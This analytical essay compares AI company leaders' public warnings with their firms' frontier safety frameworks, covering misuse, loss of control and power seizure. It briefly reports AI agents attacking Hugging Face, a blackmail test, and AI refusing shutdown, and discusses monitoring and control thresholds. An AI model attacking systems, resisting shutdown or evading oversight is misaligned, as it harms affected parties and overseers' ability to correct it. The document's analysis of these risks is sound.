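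The committee was willing to discuss loss of control. Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warning of a "rogue AI army", as Mowshowitz recounts in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. A Republican asked about the blackmail test. This suggests that a hearing about China can leave room for other dangers, though Altman had appeared before a different committee.

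### Three frightening categories

Altman said far more about danger on 22 July 2025, at a Federal Reserve conference on bank regulation. Rob Blackwell of the financial company IntraFi asked Altman what kept him up at night. Altman described three "scary categories", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025).

In the first, a "bad guy" gets superintelligence before the rest of the world has a version powerful enough to defend itself. His examples were a US adversary using it to design a bioweapon, take down the power grid, or break into the financial system and take everyone's money. He said that models' biological and cyber abilities were becoming significant, that OpenAI kept flashing "the warning lights", and that the world wasn't taking it seriously.

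The second was loss of control, in which an AI refuses to let people turn it off. Altman called this "less of a concern to me than the first category", though very grave if it happened. He said OpenAI and other companies were doing a lot of work to prevent it.

In Altman's third scenario, models "accidentally take over the world" without disobeying anyone. People come to rely on systems they don't understand, and society changes in ways nobody chose. He said that some young people already felt unable to make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything, which seemed bad to him even if the advice was good.

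Altman used chess to explain the long-term version. After computers learned to beat the best players, a person and a computer together could, for a short time, beat a computer alone. Then computers improved so much that the person only made the moves worse. Altman imagined a US president who can't do better than follow advice from "ChatGPT-7" without really understanding it, and then he imagined handing OpenAI over to the same model. Each decision to defer might be right, yet people would have given up much of their control. He and Brockman returned to this idea in their November 2026 proposal to limit superintelligence.

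Reporters disagreed about Altman's ranking. Gross (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has life-altering potential*, wrote that dependence on AI concerned Altman most. He did talk about it longest, but he also said it was harder to imagine than the other two risks, which is a good reason to spend more time explaining it. He called it "quite scary" but never said whether it worried him more than the others. He explicitly ranked only the other two, saying that a hostile adversary worried him more than loss of control, and he complained of being ignored only when discussing the adversary. So the adversary seems to have troubled him most, although the evidence for ranking it above dependence is weaker than for ranking it above loss of control.

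The adversary's identity is less clear. Gross took Altman to mean foreign adversaries, while Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*, wrote of "bad actors". Altman's words fit both readings. It would be war if a government released a plague and shut down the American power grid, but misuse by a small group if a criminal gang emptied the banks. A state seems more likely because the adversary has to get superintelligence *first*, but a gang could steal it. Altman was ranking hostile people above disobedient AI, and we can't tell from his answer whether he feared terrorism more than war.

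The adversary Altman described would be dangerous because nobody else had AI as good, while Amodei's disturbed loner would be dangerous even if everyone had the same AI. Giving many people powerful AI might therefore protect them from the adversary but also help the loner.

By September 2026 Altman had changed his ranking. He now singled out loss of control as one of the two main dangers, and no longer included a hostile adversary. He may have been responding to events, since OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

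### Summits in 2026

At the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, Altman said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside datacentres than outside them. He called for a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*.

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis met the G7 leaders in France in June. Amodei expected AI to surpass people in most domains within one to two years, and Hassabis within three to five. Altman expected systems of "astonishing power" in another year or two. TechRound, a British business site, reports that the dangers raised were cyberattacks, bioterrorism, nuclear capability and warfare, but doesn't say who raised each one. Altman asked for an international forum to set testing standards and analyze the risks impartially, according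 to the trade publication Capacity.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by July all three wanted outsiders to test leading models before release and wanted a US-led body that could restrict access to dangerous ones. This was a large change for Altman, who had told Cantwell that the country didn't need NIST's standards.

Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Amodei said that poorly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said "we could lose control of the future to AI". Both warned against concentrating AI's power in one company or country, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman wanted international standards, fast reporting of incidents and secure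 channels for sharing them.

Amodei also claimed that Anthropic had the industry's best record of preventing these risks, and Altman said OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that both companies had released new models in the previous week.

The leaders also speak to officials in private. In July 2026, Altman was due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, days after news of the OpenAI agents' escape, according to *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such meetings leave no transcript, so the public record may not show what the leaders stress most to the people they lobby.

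### Who speaks for Google

Neither Hassabis nor Legg was a witness at any of the hearings described here, and it is unclear whether either has ever testified to a legislature. Google has generally sent executives from the parent business to Congress, such as Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, who testified in 2024 about foreign interference in elections. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities* listed no one from Google among the speakers for the Security Council.

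This makes the comparison uneven. Altman and Amodei have had to put their fears and requests in writing for legislators, then answer questions they didn't choose. Hassabis's best-documented views come from interviews, where he doesn't need to propose a law. If he seems vaguer about policy, that may be because Google gives policy work to someone else. What a Google lawyer says about elections isn't good evidence of what Hassabis fears.

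### What officials heard and what readers saw

The gap between Altman's statements to officials and his essays was widest in 2025. His Senate testimony in May repeats several lines about AI progress from *Three Observations*, an essay he published that February. In the essay, his answer to authoritarian AI was to give individuals more power, but in the testimony it was American leadership and a $500 billion infrastructure project. In June, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that alignment should be solved before AI is made widely available, a condition he hadn't mentioned to the Senate.

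At a Federal Reserve conference in July, Altman complained that the world was ignoring OpenAI's warnings about biology and cyberattacks. Less than 11 weeks earlier, he had given senators a written statement that mentioned neither. The release of ChatGPT agent five days before the conference may explain some of the change, since it was the first product OpenAI treated as highly capable in biology under its own safety rules. But the company had been testing for biological risks long before his statement in May. Altman seems to have left the warning out because the senators wanted to hear about winning, then given it in July when someone asked what frightened him.

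In February 2026, OpenAI also chose what to stress for each audience. On 12 February it sent the House China committee a letter about the "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", which the policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood cites in his own testimony to the committee. Later that month, in India, Altman called for global coordination, which a company can want alongside American leadership.

The dangers Amodei emphasizes have changed less. He stressed biological risks in both his 2023 testimony and his 2026 essays, and his Paris statement closely matches what he had recently written about democracies and chips. He was more conciliatory at the UN Security Council. In his essay that month he asked for both export controls and talks with China, but ABC News doesn't list export controls among his requests to the Council. China has a permanent seat there, so he would have had an obvious reason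 to leave them out.

More tellingly, Anthropic didn't warn American legislators that their own government might abuse AI. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei ranked democratic governments second among the actors that might use AI to seize power. Seven months earlier, Clark had warned the House committee only about authoritarian states while urging American intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Amodei's 2023 testimony doesn't mention abuse by the US government either. This is consistent with Anthropic tailoring its warnings to legislators, although Amodei's views may also have developed between his testimony and the essay.

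For Hassabis, the G7 meeting offers too little to compare with anything he has published.

Altman and Amodei did not always tell officials what they wanted to hear. They asked the Security Council for common standards the day after Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, even though both men depended on the US government's goodwill. Altman's message also closely matched the two dangers he had posted about on X nine days earlier.

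## What Hassabis and Legg say in interviews

Hassabis and Legg have published nothing as long as Amodei's essays, so most of the evidence about what they fear comes from interviews. Hassabis gave most of these while he was Google DeepMind's chief executive. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported his August 2026 announcement that he was handing over the daily running of the laboratory. He is now its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.

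Interviews are somewhat less precise than essays. TIME condensed and edited its 2025 interview with Hassabis, and software transcribed his conversations at Davos and Stanford. He also uses loose phrases, such as "bad actors", that he would have to define in an essay. But he often repeats himself, and if he gives several interviewers the same answer over 18 months, it isn't a slip of the tongue, though it may be rehearsed.

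### Bad actors and systems beyond control

Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, asked Hassabis to describe the worst case. Hassabis named two "main buckets of risk". In the first, bad actors, from individuals to "rogue nations", use a helpful technology for harmful ends. In the second, AI systems become more autonomous, and people struggle to understand and control them and to build guardrails the systems can't remove.

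When Perrigo pressed him for something worse, Hassabis said that a system built to find cures could find toxins instead. At an Axios event in December 2025, he spoke of engineered pathogens and attacks on energy and water systems. He thought the attacks on infrastructure were close to happening already, though not yet with very sophisticated AI.

He named the same two risks to CNN in June 2025 and to the BBC at the India summit in February 2026. At Davos in January 2026, the moderator asked him about malign AI and then whether he had become more hopeful or more worried. With little prompting, he began his answer on risk with bad actors.

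Hassabis was least specific about misuse in his conversation with Jonathan Levin, Stanford's president, which McDowell (2026) published in June. He called AI a "dual purpose technology" but didn't say who might misuse it or how. He talked about safety mainly as something that competition between companies puts at risk. Levin asked mostly about science, public opinion and regulation, so the omission is weak evidence that Hassabis has changed his mind.

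In September, Hassabis, Legg and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that their opening essay lists cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, along with "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems".

In October, at a summit in Dublin, Hassabis called the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots". The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reports that he thought current systems were too weak to do major damage, but that bigger incidents could come within a year or two if security didn't catch up. These incidents combine the two dangers he warns about. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a failure of control, but it did the kind of harm he usually expects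 from criminals.

### He doesn't say which is worse

Hassabis told CNN that both dangers worried him more than job losses. He doesn't seem to have ranked one above the other. In the TIME interview he called the first "a really hard conundrum to solve" and the second "an extremely difficult challenge".

Hassabis doesn't rank the risks by likelihood because he thinks researchers don't yet understand the risk of losing control of AI well enough to quantify it. When Perrigo asked whether AI systems would seek power and escape human control by default, or only in an unlikely extreme case, Hassabis said nobody knew. He cited the disagreement among winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as a sign of this uncertainty. He thought there was some evidence that control might be easier than the worst pessimists expected, but he still considered the risk significant.

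The institute's essay places cyber and biological risks in the present and loss of control in the future. Amodei expects them in roughly the same order.

Hassabis may also think that loss of control is easier to solve than misuse by bad actors. At Davos he was confident that the best researchers could make AI technically safe if they had enough time and worked together. He has expressed no similar confidence about bad actors. In the TIME interview he described that problem as giving scientists access to powerful AI while denying it to people who would abuse it. More research can't fully settle who belongs in which group.

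An audience member at Davos asked why we see no sign of other civilisations. Some people think it is because advanced technology destroys its makers. Hassabis replied that if AI had destroyed them, we should see the AIs or the structures they built. That is a fair answer about AI that outlives its makers and spreads through space. It doesn't cover the other danger he describes, people misusing AI, because a civilisation that used obedient AI to kill itself with a plague might leave nothing to see.

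### From individuals to rogue nations

Amodei distinguishes small groups, which might cause destruction, from powerful states, which he fears more because they might take lasting control. Hassabis puts lone criminals and hostile governments in one category, so we can't tell from his wording whether he also fears states more.

His examples suggest that he has destruction in mind even when the bad actor is a state. Toxins, pathogens and attacks on water systems kill people or cut off what they need, but they are not ways to watch a population, silence it or stay in power forever. "Rogue nations" is also a narrow term. American officials have generally used it for countries such as North Korea and Iran, whereas Amodei's list begins with the Chinese Communist Party and the governments of democracies that lead in AI.

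Hassabis's remedy for this danger is to restrict access, which works against terrorists and small states that need someone else's model. It does little about China, whose companies build their own, and nothing about a government that is already a trusted customer.

In the TIME interview, Perrigo put an argument close to Amodei's to Hassabis. He suggested that citizens won democracy largely because they could refuse to work and could threaten to overthrow the state, and that AGI might take both powers away. Hassabis answered "Maybe" and said that democracy had problems too, that people might evolve towards something better, and that society would need a new political philosophy. He didn't mention surveillance or repression.

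He answered without preparation, and TIME shortened the interview, so it would be unfair to conclude that he is indifferent to democracy. But he discussed how people should govern themselves in a time of plenty, whereas Amodei would have discussed who commands the drones.

Levin gave Hassabis another chance to discuss the subject at Stanford, when he listed "state control" among the reasons Americans dislike AI. Hassabis agreed that the public was right to worry, then talked about the speed of change, the benefits to medicine and the way his rivals communicate. He came closest to discussing state control when he said that it would be wrong for only "a few companies or even a few nations" to benefit from AI, but he was talking about sharing wealth, which a dictator could do without giving up control.

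Hassabis and Legg mention war even less often, and in the TIME interview Hassabis presents AI partly as a cure for it. He argued that scarcity is a major source of conflict, because one side can gain resources only if another loses them. If AI helped make energy almost free, he said, water would be plentiful too, since desalination needs only energy and seawater. Perrigo objected that land would still be finite. Hassabis conceded that people would probably still want power and that politics would have to deal with it. That is a major concession, because many wars have been about power, security or belief.

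### Selling AI to armed forces

Hassabis did talk about hostile governments when Perrigo asked whether he had compromised on military work to get the resources to build AGI. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that nobody would use the lab's technology for military purposes. By 2025 it was selling that technology to militaries, including those of the United States and Israel. Google had also dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons two months before the interview, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote.

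"No, I don't think so," Hassabis said. He argued that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take it for granted any more that democratic values would win. He added that anyone can now download fairly good models and use them for anything. He said Google's specialised work for governments would concentrate on what the company does best, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, and that it had a "moral duty" to help with those.

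The argument that similar models are already available is the weakest. If an army can download a model nearly as good as Google's, selling to it does little harm but also does little to defend democracy. Few people would object to work on cyber defence and biosecurity, but citing it leaves open what armed forces may do with Google's general models. Hassabis also said that "nothing's changed" about the company's principles, since the benefits must still substantially outweigh the risks. Under that standard, Google judges each case separately, whereas the 2014 promise ruled out a whole category of uses.

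His remark about democratic values is the closest he comes in these interviews to Amodei's fear of authoritarian power. He made it to explain why Google works with armed forces, and when he described the worst outcomes of AI earlier in the interview, he didn't include the defeat of democracy. He may sincerely fear authoritarian power but rank it below his other two fears, or he may have mentioned democratic values because the question was awkward.

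### The same questions at Davos

The best direct comparison between Hassabis and Amodei comes from their World Economic Forum conversation in January 2026, where they answered many of the same questions and heard each other's answers. Both wanted more time before AGI, rejected the idea that disaster is inevitable, and thought the most important thing to watch over the next year was whether AI systems could build better AI systems.

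They differed about how to get more time. Hassabis brought up the rivalry between the United States and China himself when asked about a public backlash against AI. He treated it as a coordination problem and said that countries needed a shared understanding, with minimum safety standards for releasing AI, and that a "slightly slower pace" would help society adjust.

Amodei said he would also prefer Hassabis's slower timeline, but that competition with "geopolitical adversaries" ruled it out unless America stopped selling chips to China. If it did, he said, the race would be only between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work that out. He compared selling the chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because the sale made money for Boeing.

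Hassabis's main concern about the race, then, is that it leaves less time to make AI safe, whoever is ahead. Amodei shares that concern but also cares who wins. Hassabis probably fears Chinese power less than Amodei does, since he discussed the rivalry so even-handedly. This is an inference from his tone, though, and Beddoes asked only Amodei whether the geopolitical risks had grown and what he thought of America's chip sales.

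### A referee for the race

When Perrigo asked what kept him up at night, Hassabis named international standards and cooperation between countries, companies and researchers in the last steps before AGI, rather than bad actors or runaway systems. Nine months later, at Davos, when Beddoes asked whether governments grasped the scale of the change, Hassabis said he was also kept awake by what would happen to people's sense of meaning and purpose. These remarks are poor evidence of a ranking, but the first fits his other statements, since cooperation is his remedy for both bad actors and runaway systems.

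At Stanford, Hassabis explained why he thinks cooperation is so difficult. Chatbots turned AI into a commercial product, he said, and companies now compete as fiercely as any ever have, while countries race each other too. He would have preferred to build AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the best scientists could check each other's work, even if it took ten years longer. Specialised systems for medicine could have been released along the way.

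He called the result a prisoners' dilemma. If a rival takes extra time to make its model safe, a company gains customers by releasing first, and if the rival doesn't, the company loses customers by waiting. Each company is better off releasing early in both cases, so they all do, although all of them would be better off if they all waited. Good intentions won't solve this, so somebody has to change what each company gains by going first.

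In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a way to do that in a rare essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants an American-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices stockbrokers under government oversight. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the new body would check the most capable models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous.

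Amodei would give the power to block unsafe models to a government agency, while Hassabis prefers a body at arm's length from governments. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), they differ mainly about who should hold this power. Hassabis said at Stanford that ordinary regulation is too slow for a field that changes every week, and that the leading laboratories see the latest dangers first. This reason is more practical than a fear of governments, which might well lead someone to the same preference.

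An American-led body is very different from the agreement with China that Hassabis seemed to want at Davos. It could end the race between American companies, but China would have little reason to obey it. In Dublin he backed an international body, with a certification process that would adapt as the technology changed. He hadn't signed a letter in which more than 400 scientists asked for similar limits, according to InternetUA's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026).

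### Legg's older and clearer ranking

Legg speaks in public less often than Hassabis, but he has explicitly ranked two of the dangers. In a 2011 written interview for the forum LessWrong, he named AI as the greatest risk this century and an engineered pathogen as a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. He was thinking mainly of machines that act against people, so he ranked loss of control slightly ahead of biological weapons.

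This statement is valuable because Legg made it when DeepMind was about a year old, had no product to sell and wouldn't belong to Google for another three years. His fear of uncontrolled AI can't have come from Google's interests, though he was already raising money to build the technology he feared. The statement also suggests that DeepMind's founders had something like Hassabis's pair of concerns from the start, as Hassabis says they did.

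Legg's recent statements are mostly about how soon AGI will arrive and whether safety can keep up. He uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the mental work most people typically do. Full AGI would also match rare human achievements, such as developing a new scientific theory. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. In September 2026 he still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), which reported on his interview with the *Financial Times*.

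In the same interview he said that AI's abilities must not outpace safety measures, and he called Amodei's proposal to slow down "worth considering". This was milder than what Amodei and Altman were saying that month. He wanted more discussion of how a slowdown would work, and he didn't commit Google to anything or take up Amodei's condition that democracies must keep their lead over China.

### A scientist's focus or an executive's caution

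Hassabis says far less about authoritarian power than Amodei does or Altman did in 2024. He may think like a scientist and focus on problems that research can solve, or he may avoid the subject because Alphabet is a listed company that needs the goodwill of governments and sells to some of them.

Considerable evidence supports the scientific explanation. Hassabis told TIME that he sees himself as a scientist first and an entrepreneur second. He regularly leaves social questions to other experts, asking economists to work out how to share wealth and philosophers to think about purpose. He might leave the subject of authoritarian power to others too. Legg, a founder of the company, was already thinking mainly about uncontrolled AI and pathogens in a 2011 interview, before Google had any say.

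But Hassabis also talks about politics. He has designed a regulator, described the rivalry between the United States and China, and said what a fair distribution of AI's benefits would look like. He also cared enough about military power to get the 2014 promise from Google. All this makes it harder to attribute his silence about repression to a narrow focus on science.

An executive's caution would explain why Hassabis will say that countries are racing, which offends nobody, but rarely says which government he would fear if it won. He is less cautious with remarks that could irritate colleagues and rivals but are unlikely to lose Google a government contract. At Google's developer conference in May, he said that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", the point at which AI transforms the world beyond prediction. Levin joked that Google's press team might not have been thrilled.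 At Stanford, Hassabis also said that some of his peers were far too certain and suggested that raising money might be one motive.

The five essays on the new DeepMind Institute's website cover the transparency of AI reasoning, economic policy, utopian thinking, and Hassabis's framework. None has a title about authoritarian government or war. The institute's directors say its essays don't represent Google's official view, so its writers should have more freedom than a chief executive on a stage. The absence of these subjects from the titles therefore suggests a real lack of interest slightly more than it suggests caution. But this is weak evidence, because there are so few essays and because Hassabis and Manyika, who both work for Google's parent company, help run the institute.

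Private records from before and after the sale to Google would be much better evidence than interviews. If Hassabis wrote to colleagues about dictators using AI but left them out of his interviews, caution would probably explain the omission. If his letters were mostly about alignment and pathogens, he probably says in public what he thinks. Anything he says after leaving Alphabet would also help, but his move in August 2026 only took him from running the laboratory to a senior post at the parent company.

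On the present evidence, the scientific explanation accounts well for the two dangers he chose, but caution better explains why he says so little about particular governments. The easiest way to learn more would be to ask him. Perrigo, Beddoes and Levin all questioned him at length, but none asked whether he would fear a terrorist with powerful AI more than a government that nobody could remove.

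## Which dangers the companies' own safety rules cover

Hassabis says little about governments in interviews, but Google DeepMind publishes rules that list the dangers it tests its models for. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar rules. These documents may include priorities that the companies' leaders don't mention when they speak publicly.

### How a threshold works

Twelve AI developers had published such rules when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The rules share a basic design. Each company names a danger and describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that danger much worse. It then tests its models for that ability. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards before the company may release it or, in some cases, continue developing it.

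OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and security against theft, because a thief could remove the safeguards. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological weapon itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

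The table compares the latest published version of each company's safety rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from July and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from April. OpenAI's framework is a year older, and the company announced in August 2026 that it would revise it.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds, for known and new weapons | Two thresholds, High and Critical | Two thresholds, for significant and severe harm; also cover nuclear and radiological weapons |
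| Cyberattack | None | Two thresholds | One threshold |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds |
| Loss of control | One threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | None of its own; related abilities under research | One threshold, for stealth and awareness of its situation |
| Manipulation | None | None since April 2025 | One exploratory threshold |
| Seizure of power | None | None | None |
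| War | None | None | None |

None of the three companies has a threshold for seizure of power or war. The other gaps in their safety rules match the leaders' public statements poorly. For example, Amodei says cyber risks have already arrived and wants the law to require tests for them, yet Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic still restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, so a company may act on a danger even without a threshold for it.

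In 2023 Altman told the Senate that AI's power to manipulate people was one of his greatest concerns, and OpenAI's first framework had a threshold for models that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem but thinks OpenAI should still track it. The removal looks worse now that Altman warns of a company using AI to impose its worldview on everyone, since a very persuasive model would be an obvious way to do that.

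Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, though it calls the research "nascent". It sets only moderate security for models that reach it because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself.

### Three ways to measure runaway research

All three companies have thresholds for automated AI research, partly because it could bring on the other dangers faster than anyone could prepare for them. But they define these thresholds differently.

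OpenAI's Critical threshold requires either a superhuman AI researcher or AI progress about five times as fast as in 2024, kept up for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires either models that could replace all its researchers and engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Google DeepMind's higher threshold requires AI that can do all the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost.

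A model would therefore probably cross Anthropic's threshold at a smaller acceleration than OpenAI's. But since July 2026 Anthropic has specified that progress must actually speed up. If AI did most of the research while other sources of progress ran out, the pace might stay the same and the model wouldn't cross this part of the threshold. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace may well stay steady. That makes sense if the worry is a sudden explosion in capability, but less so if the worry is that people no longer understand the research.

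In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that this was getting difficult to rule out and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

### What happens when a model crosses the line

OpenAI's strictest rule had its first serious test on 7 August 2026, when the company determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold and required stricter isolation and monitoring for work with Astra. It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models use.

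Less than four weeks after that determination, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and says that stronger protections against misuse and misalignment were in place. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that the company was still writing a framework to codify its new training safeguards at the end of September. Reaching the threshold led to costs and a short delay, but some development continued throughout.

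It is unclear how much of the delay the rule caused. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, which gave OpenAI a separate reason to stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI insisted that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack.

Anthropic's rules used to be firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay its most capable models if it is clearly ahead, or if its rivals have shown that they can contain the risk and it hasn't matched them. In other cases it may still pause but hasn't committed to doing so.

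Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. Amodei makes nearly the same argument about democracies and China. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model is safe to release, it may also consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk.

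Each company also judges its own models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

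### Biology in practice

All three companies first applied their stronger biological safeguards within about ten weeks of each other. Anthropic did so as a precaution in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, because after tests that included the planning exercises described earlier, it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, also as a precaution and without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its alert level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is below the threshold itself.

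None of the companies waited for proof of the danger before taking precautions. That was reasonable, since only an attack would prove it conclusively. The laboratory trial that summer found that AI helped novices much less than the companies had feared. The precautions also show that leaders' public statements are a poor guide to their companies' priorities. Amodei writes about biological weapons at length and Altman hardly mentions them in his essays, yet their companies adopted similar precautions two months apart.

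Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and tighter security. Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, and just before it had to meet its security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main biological danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the classifiers than from an employee stealing the model. This follows from Amodei's view that the danger lies in the number of people who might try to cause harm.

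Anthropic's current policy sets two thresholds, one for each of two kinds of attacker. The lower threshold covers people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, who want to make known weapons. The higher one covers well-resourced teams that want to develop new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses the higher threshold if it can replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit.

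In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to the model's system card. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

The November judgement depends heavily on how Anthropic defines the higher threshold. In June, Anthropic said that an earlier model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. That is consistent with the November judgement, because helping a team is less than replacing its scarcest expert. But Anthropic had reworded the higher threshold only in May, saying the change better matched the threat it was concerned about.

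The estimates behind such thresholds are rough at every company. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of possible harm "highly uncertain" because there is little history to learn from. It uses them mainly to decide which scenarios to test first.

### What Google DeepMind leaves out

Google DeepMind explained its choice of dangers in April 2025 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues that Legg co-wrote. The paper separates four sources of severe harm:

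- *Misuse*: a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- *Misalignment*: the AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
- *Mistakes*: the AI system causes harm without realising it, for example by overloading a power line that it didn't know needed repair.
- *Structural risks*: harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and changing any one of them wouldn't have prevented it.

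The paper covers only misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already makes disasters from human error very rare in many industries and should work for AI too. It leaves out structural risks because each needs its own solution, often one that requires new norms or institutions that a single developer can't create.

A war that starts because two countries are racing to build AI would be a structural risk. Whether a seizure of power counts as misuse depends on whether the developer approves of it. A gang that stole a model and used it to stage a coup would be misusing it, but the definition wouldn't cover a government that bought the model and used it to crush its opponents with the developer's approval. It also wouldn't cover a coup by the developer itself. The definitions are based on the assumption that the developer's intentions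 are good, which is convenient for engineers designing safeguards but leaves out some of the actors on Amodei's list.

Google's current framework mentions structural risks only in connection with automated AI research, which could make them worse. For the misuse dangers it covers, the framework concludes that existing controls, such as background checks and limits on access, are enough to deal with employees who might abuse a model.

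Anthropic is more worried about insiders. It recommends that once AI can automate research, every leading developer should be able to show that no insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", could use its models to cause a catastrophe. It says the same threshold is meant to guard against rapid changes in the global balance of power, and lists weapons development among the fields AI might transform. This is the closest any of the three frameworks comes to a rule about seizure of power.

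But that standard for insiders is a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet it alone. It plans to keep records of all important AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by both people and models. That could catch an employee who secretly trained a model to serve one person, but it would be less useful against an executive who could control the investigation.

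### Bans on helping to seize power

Explicit bans appear in other documents. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. A constitution, or "model spec" at OpenAI, describes how the model should behave, and the company trains the model to follow it.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 includes a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. More generally, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It reasons that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and that Claude should refuse as a soldier or official might. This addresses Amodei's fear that a ruler with AI would no longer need human helpers.

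The autumn 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* rules out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding people's participation in civic life. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent. But when Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, it also dropped a pledge not to build surveillance technology that violates international norms.

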